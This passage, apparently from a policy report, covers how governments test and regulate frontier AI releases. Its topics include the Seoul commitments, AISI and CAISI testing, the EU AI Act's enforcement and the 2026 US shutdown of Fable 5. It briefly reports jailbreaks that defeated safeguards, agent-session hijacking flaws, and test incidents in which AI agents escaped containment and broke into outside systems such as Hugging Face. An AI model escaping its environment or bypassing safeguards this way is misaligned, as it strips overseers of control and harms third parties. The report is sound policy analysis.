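- explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks

The third promise was the first time so many companies had agreed that a danger could stop a release. But each company would set its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them. About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. California's SB 53 has since made it a legal requirement for large developers to publish and follow such a framework.

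Access improved after Seoul. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024, and AISI shared the results with its American counterpart. On 29 August, the US body signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models both before and after release. This was 21 months after ChatGPT's launch and nearly ten months after Bletchley. The agreements were voluntary and left the companies in control of the launch date.

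The British and American bodies then jointly tested two models, starting with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured how well it could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American testers also tried to break its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the testers published their report 28 days later.

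The second was OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The American testers found that o1 solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best of the earlier models they compared it with. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed 13 days later. In both cases the company could read the results before launch, but the public could read them only after release.

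### How long the tests lasted

AISI and CAISI have rarely disclosed how many days they had to test a model. More is known about the companies' own testing, which includes work by outside experts the companies invite.

| Model | Release | Reported time for safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About one week for tests of dangerous capabilities |
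| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |

The figure for GPT-4o comes from a Washington Post report of July 2024. Employees said that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into a week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

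The Financial Times reported the figure for o3 in April 2025. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days could miss such capabilities. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

The table probably exaggerates the decline in testing time, because GPT-4's six months included time spent adjusting the model. Testers of later models could also reuse methods from earlier ones. Even so, a fall from months to days is large, and it happened while models were becoming more capable.

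### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, first to paying subscribers and within days to everyone. It published no safety report until about three weeks later, when it released a short one that mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 British members of Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. TIME reported that Google had given AISI the model only after releasing it. Google said it was honouring its public commitments, and it had earlier defended the missing report by saying the model was experimental.

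Google's defence is weak on the timing. It had released the model in the ordinary sense of the word, and a model that anybody can use exposes the public to the same risks whatever its label. But no official had the power to settle the argument, and the Seoul text did not clearly require a report on the first day. The text also did not require government testing, since a company can explain "how, if at all" governments took part by answering that they did not.

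### Did the results change anything?

Government testing has led companies to change their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining them with another technique, an attacker could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that month that one jailbreak the government teams found had led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just patching them.

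AISI's figures suggest that some protections have improved. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Much of that gain must come from the companies' own work. Even so, AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested.

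No public evidence shows that a government test result delayed a launch before 2026. OpenAI chose to postpone a downloadable model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, but nothing suggests that a government finding prompted the decision. A short delay could have gone unnoticed, since the test results are largely confidential. Many of the flaws that testers report are also quick to fix. There is no known case from these years in which testers found a danger that the developer could not fix in time, which would reveal more about whether government testing can delay a launch.

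### From safety to action and impact

Later summits in the series gave safety less attention, as their names suggest. The Bletchley meeting was called a "Safety Summit", the February 2025 meeting in Paris an "Action Summit", and the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi an "Impact Summit".

| Summit | Main theme of the declaration | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of frontier models | Signed | Signed | Signed |
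| Seoul, May 2024 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access and economic benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed |

In Paris the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain refused to sign the declaration for a different reason. Its government thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Three days after the summit ended, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

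At New Delhi, leading developers made new voluntary commitments to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. These commitments are useful for understanding AI's effects in poorer countries but have little to do with when a model is released. The US delegation endorsed the declaration, but its head, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected global governance of AI.

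### A request from Washington

AISI's access to new models depended on the American government as well as on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model.

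The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that American developers could again share models with Britain before release. In the meantime, the British government had no legal means of obtaining Mythos 5.1, even though it had the better-funded testing body.

### The Paris Call

International talks focused on safety again that autumn. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the call's first signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies.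 It added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

The developers that signed promised to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks
- support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
- have ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use

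Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to share warnings of serious incidents.

None of this is legally binding. The text calls for "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so a country without such standards commits to nothing new on this point by signing. The Paris Call is weaker than the Bletchley statement on the timing of tests, because it asks for evaluation without tying it to a model's release, while the Bletchley statement provided for testing both before and after deployment. The Paris Call also covers shutdowns, which the Bletchley statement did not.

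The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, which sets no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

### The Manchester Compact

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that could include both the United States and China. Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

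1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact does not yet exist. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are political promises, so even if it adopted the compact, officials would need national laws to stop a release. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's help to companies that want an independent evaluation.

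The proposal followed a warning from AISI. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, AISI wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Britain could require testing at home without waiting for the G20. Burnham's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement first. Three years after Bletchley, British testers can still test only what the companies choose to give them.

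### Can testers without a veto affect the date?

Sunak defended the voluntary approach in October 2023 by asking how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Testing is a reasonable response to this form of the Collingridge dilemma. AISI also started work within months, while a statute would have taken years. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

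Testers may also get more access through goodwill than through a law. To find out what a model could do in the worst case, they may want a version without safeguards or a view of its private reasoning, and a company that distrusts its regulator might supply only what the law demands. In return, governments can offer tests that a company could not design alone, because they hold secret information about weapons and foreign hackers.

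In the same speech, Sunak said that the companies should not be left to mark their own homework. Under the voluntary system, however, they still choose whether to submit their models for testing and how to respond to the results. The system helps companies that want to fix flaws, as with the repairs to ChatGPT Agent. But the tests are least dependable when a launch is most rushed, because a company in a hurry can shorten or skip them, as Google apparently did with AISI's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

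Testers could have some influence on a model's release date without a veto. If they published a serious finding before the launch, customers and politicians might press the company to wait, but the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out too late for that. A compulsory minimum testing period would affect the date more directly, because a company could not launch until that period ended. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul commitments set one, and the US executive order of June 2026 asks only for voluntary access up to 30 days before release.

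## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a frontier model, which British testers still lack. It can also make a developer take a model off the EU market. Both powers come from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed 19 months before ChatGPT's launch but could not enforce against model developers until 44 months after it.

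### How models got into the Act

The EU looked fast in 2023 mainly because it was already negotiating a draft law. That draft, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, so the governments had settled their text before anyone could judge the product's effects. They wanted general-purpose systems to meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI if people might use them for a purpose such as hiring. But the Commission would have had up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to work out how those requirements should apply.

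The European Parliament had time to respond to ChatGPT, and on 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28 for separate duties on "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models. Before releasing one, developers would have had to register it in an EU database and show that they had reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. In May, while this text was circulating, Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

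In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models. France was home to Mistral AI and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that hoped to compete with American developers. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow a code of conduct and publish facts about their models, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate how people used AI rather than the underlying technology. Supporters of binding rules replied that a small company building an app on someone else's model could not fix faults in that model.

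Negotiators reached a deal on the Act on 8 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch. The deal put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. The rules were binding and backed by fines, as the Parliament wanted, but a code of practice would fill in the details, which was a concession to France, Germany and Italy.

The EU was slower with the AI Act than with the Digital Services Act, its law for platforms, counting from each law's proposal. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the largest platforms had to comply 32 months later. The AI Act's first duties on models took effect 51 months after the Commission proposed it.

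### The dates and the Digital Omnibus

| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | −19 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | 0 |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position | 6½ |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 12 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 20 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models | 32 |
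| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 44 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for older models | 56 |

The EU's first binding duties on frontier developers therefore date from August 2025, when ChatGPT was not yet three years old. Facebook was almost 14 when Germany's law on illegal posts first bound it. But the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce the EU duties for the first year, according to the law firm WSGR.

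Models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. Developers replace models so often that many of these will probably be withdrawn before they have to meet the requirements.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The main rules for high-risk AI, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover moved to August 2028. The Omnibus also gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking output in a way that software can detect. The high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 draft, will now take effect more than two years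 after the model rules, which negotiators added midway.

The Omnibus proposal would also affect the AI Office's workload. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that it would make the office the sole supervisor of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying model. The office would also supervise AI features inside very large online platforms.

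### What developers must do

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger that could affect the EU as a whole.

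That second threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and California's SB 53. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B all fell below the American threshold but above the European one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, and it can raise or lower the threshold as the technology changes.

The duties are in four articles:

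- *Article 52, for systemic-risk models.* The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides.
- *Article 53, for all general-purpose models.* The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.
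- *Article 54, for developers outside the EU.* They must appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model there.
- *Article 55, for systemic-risk models.* The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model from attackers.

The systemic risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the paperwork for authorities and other companies or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

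These duties cover more ground than SB 53. California has no equivalent of the early notification or the copyright policy, and SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk, while the EU requires it to reduce the risk. But Article 55 sets no acceptable level of risk, so developers need more guidance to know what to do.

### The Code of Practice

Most of that guidance is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

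A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it may release a model only if it judges that the model's risks meet them. This resembles the ban on risky releases that Newsom vetoed in California, except that the company sets the standard as well as applying it. The developer must also let qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

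The code also requires the developer to give the AI Office its safety report, called the Model Report, by the time it releases the model in the EU. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. With this extension, a developer can release a frontier model about three weeks before officials have the full account of its risks.

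The code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

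Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. By not signing, Meta avoided the code's specific deadlines but can expect more of these requests.

### From the threshold to release

Suppose an American developer that has signed the code plans to train its first systemic-risk model. It expects to use 5 × 10^25 operations over 100 days, or 5 × 10^23 a day. Training will pass the threshold after

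10^25 ÷ (5 × 10^23) = 20 days.

But the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts earlier, because the developer knows from its plan that the model will pass the threshold. The dates below are invented, but the intervals between them follow the Act and the code.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer settles its training plan |
| 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
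| 1 February | Training begins |
| 15 February | Last day to adopt a safety framework, four weeks after the notification |
| 20 February | Training passes 10^25 operations |
| 11 May | Training ends, and the developer runs its final tests |
| 15 June | The developer sends its Model Report and releases the model in the EU |
| 6 July | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one in June |

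By 15 June the developer also needs an EU representative, its technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

The Commission learns about the model nearly five months before Europeans can use it, which is more warning than SB 53 gives California. The developer never has to wait for a reply. It could release the model to the public the same day it sends its report, before the AI Office has read the report. Testing and reporting take time, so a developer that left its testing until May might miss its launch date, but the leading developers already do both.

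Under the Act, a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must pass a "conformity assessment" before anyone sells it, though the developer usually carries out the assessment itself. Lawmakers did not extend this requirement to general-purpose models.

### The power to withdraw a model

The Commission's control over release comes from what it can do if something goes wrong. Christoph describes three powers that increase in severity:

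1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access, including to source code. It can do this if the documents prove insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to obey the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

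Restricting a model means limiting its availability, for example to certain customers. Withdrawing it means the developer can no longer supply it to new users, and recalling it means taking it away from existing users. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, all three amount to changing who can log in.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer that breaks its duties, refuses access or gives false answers. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The 3 percent ceiling is half that of the Digital Services Act.

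The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requiring any measure. If the developer offers to address the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. TikTok's rewards programme left the EU through a very similar process, in which the threat of an order worked within two days. A developer might also give in quickly, because switching off one model in the EU would harm it less than a long dispute with the regulator that supervises all its other models.

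The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which implies that the Commission could use the power before the model's launch. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

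The text partly supports both. The duty to notify begins before release, so the Act must cover some unreleased models. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a release. Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", by which lawmakers meant deliberate trials outside the laboratory. They do not seem to have considered a model leaving the laboratory without permission, as happened in the summer of 2026.

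### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. The AI Office received its powers just as these incidents had shown that two signatories of the Code of Practice could lose control of their own tests.

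The office had planned to start gently, by talking with developers. The European Commission's website for questions about the Act describes "technical compliance dialogues" about how developers assess and reduce risk as "a first tool of choice". The Commission had held these dialogues for a year and wrote that it would continue or intensify them after 2 August, using its formal powers where they were not enough.

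The AI Office still took its first formal step quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers a "Simple request for information" on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that this was the first use of the new powers. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that about 30 companies received the request.

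At first it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office, and that the Commission would not say whether these two were included. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. On 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to which it had been given access.

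The case against the two companies then built up slowly:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| September | The Commission acknowledges that OpenAI never reported a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a software library service |
| 9 October | The Act's panel of independent scientists holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received formal requests for information |
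| November | The Commission asks both companies for further details |
| 6 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open that month |

The October report was Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Lawyers quoted there think the exemption for research puts the tests outside the office's authority. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc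 (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Four months after receiving its powers, the Commission had asked many questions but had announced no fine or restriction on any model. It took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, so this pace is not especially slow by its own standards, but it is slow for a technology in which a developer may replace a model before an investigation into it ends. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can answer a complaint by saying it has shut down one model and now uses another.

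The office is also small. It had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the powers used early, suggested concentrating the existing staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

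Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter in November urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report, such as how much computing power they used.

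### Has the Act delayed products?

Companies have long warned that it would. Kaplan said the Code of Practice would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause before the main duties took effect. Several well-known AI products have in fact reached the EU late or not at all:

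| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Likely or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's website | July 2023 | May 2024 | Anthropic did not cite the Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU developers | Meta cited unpredictable regulation, mainly privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act |
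| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific law |

None of these cases is good evidence against the AI Act. All four products came out before August 2025, when the duties on models began, and Claude's website opened in the EU before the Act entered into force. OpenAI also withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply. Meta's complaint was about training on Europeans' data, while Apple's was about competition law. The same dispute with privacy regulators over training data had held back Meta's chatbot.

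A company might still have held a product back while it worked out what the Act would require. This could explain part of Sora's 81-day delay, but it is hard to check because companies seldom publish their legal advice. The pattern fits privacy and competition law better, because those laws already applied or were about to.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and Europeans got it at the same time as Americans. A launch that soon would have been very difficult if the Act had required clearance, or even a fixed waiting period.

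Comparing release dates in Europe and America would miss a delay that affected both. If a developer spent an extra two weeks on tests for its Model Report and then launched everywhere at once, the EU release would not look late, and outsiders could not detect the delay. The larger developers have a reason to do this, since one set of tests can serve for both SB 53 and the code. The Act is also meant to cause this kind of delay, because lawmakers wanted developers to look for dangers before releasing a model.

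By September 2026 the argument had partly reversed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. Soares reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to bring the leading developers together to discuss it. When journalists asked whether the EU needed new safeguards, a Commission spokesperson said it already had "everything in place".

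## The US restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners could use it to repair their own systems first. Two months later the US government forced Anthropic to take two of the model's successors offline, and then asked OpenAI to hold back its next release.

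### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic imposed this limit itself. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the first users were companies that maintain critical infrastructure, and they were to look for weaknesses and patch them. OpenAI had also withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. The main danger then was misleading text, while Mythos could help someone break into computers.

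The announcement alarmed an administration that had tried to keep government out of AI. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had promised to drop a Biden-era export rule on AI because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before deployment. The department later deleted the details from its website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

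Officials also drafted an executive order. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the White House had planned a 90-day review period for new models. The president dropped that plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies in their race with China, and the final order allowed 30 days.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of its text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. Section 3 concerns the release of models, and the only danger it addresses is hacking. It gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create two things:

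- *Classified benchmarks.* These are secret tests of a model's hacking ability, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, makes that decision.
- *A voluntary framework.* A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get it early.

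Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to trusted partners, who get it before the public. The order sets no length for the partners' period, so a developer that gives the government the full 30 days could delay its general release by well over a month. A developer could also offer the government just two days. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests reveal a danger.

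Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Biden's order had set a public threshold for the number of operations used in training. A test of what a model can do is a better guide to danger, and developers cannot escape it by training more efficiently. But developers cannot determine for themselves whether a model will be covered, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat all companies alike.

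### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that screened for dangerous requests and blocked the answers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

The US government had already helped to test Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, Britain's AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

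Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of the safeguards against hacking. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to the administration. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, wherever they lived.

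American citizens could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 0 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners |
| 12 June | 3 | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic shuts down both models worldwide |
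| 16 June | 7 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | 14 | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | 17 | The Commerce Department lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | 21 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | 22 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 was therefore available for only about three of its first 22 days. Italy kept ChatGPT offline for longer, 29 days, but only within its own borders and after the chatbot had been public for four months.

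The partial easing of 26 June covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It also let those organizations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, use Mythos 5 again. Rozenshtein (2026) had pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the original directive's ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and the easing removed that risk.

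### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's account. As Rozenshtein summarizes it, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites a White House official who told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to multiple sources, officials had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

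Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government had described the evidence only verbally. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials also gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

In these accounts, officials asked for Fable's withdrawal before they ordered it, but the accounts differ on how much Anthropic knew when it had to decide and how serious the weakness was. Administration officials told Fox Business that the weakness gave access to the full hacking abilities of the Mythos model. Anthropic found in its tests that the weakness exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results.

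The public evidence favors Anthropic's view of how serious the issue was. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported that view in an open letter, and the Commerce Department did not restrict the other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that testers from CAISI, the department's AI testing center, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. But that is Anthropic's description of CAISI's view, and the government has not published its own evidence.

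Officials had a reason to act quickly. Fable was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so the safeguards were the main thing keeping its dangerous abilities from the public. If officials believed that Friday that the safeguards had failed, waiting several days for a full analysis would also have been risky.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Hostility toward Anthropic may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because two weeks later the administration also held back a model from OpenAI, with which it had no such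 quarrel.

### The terms of Fable's return

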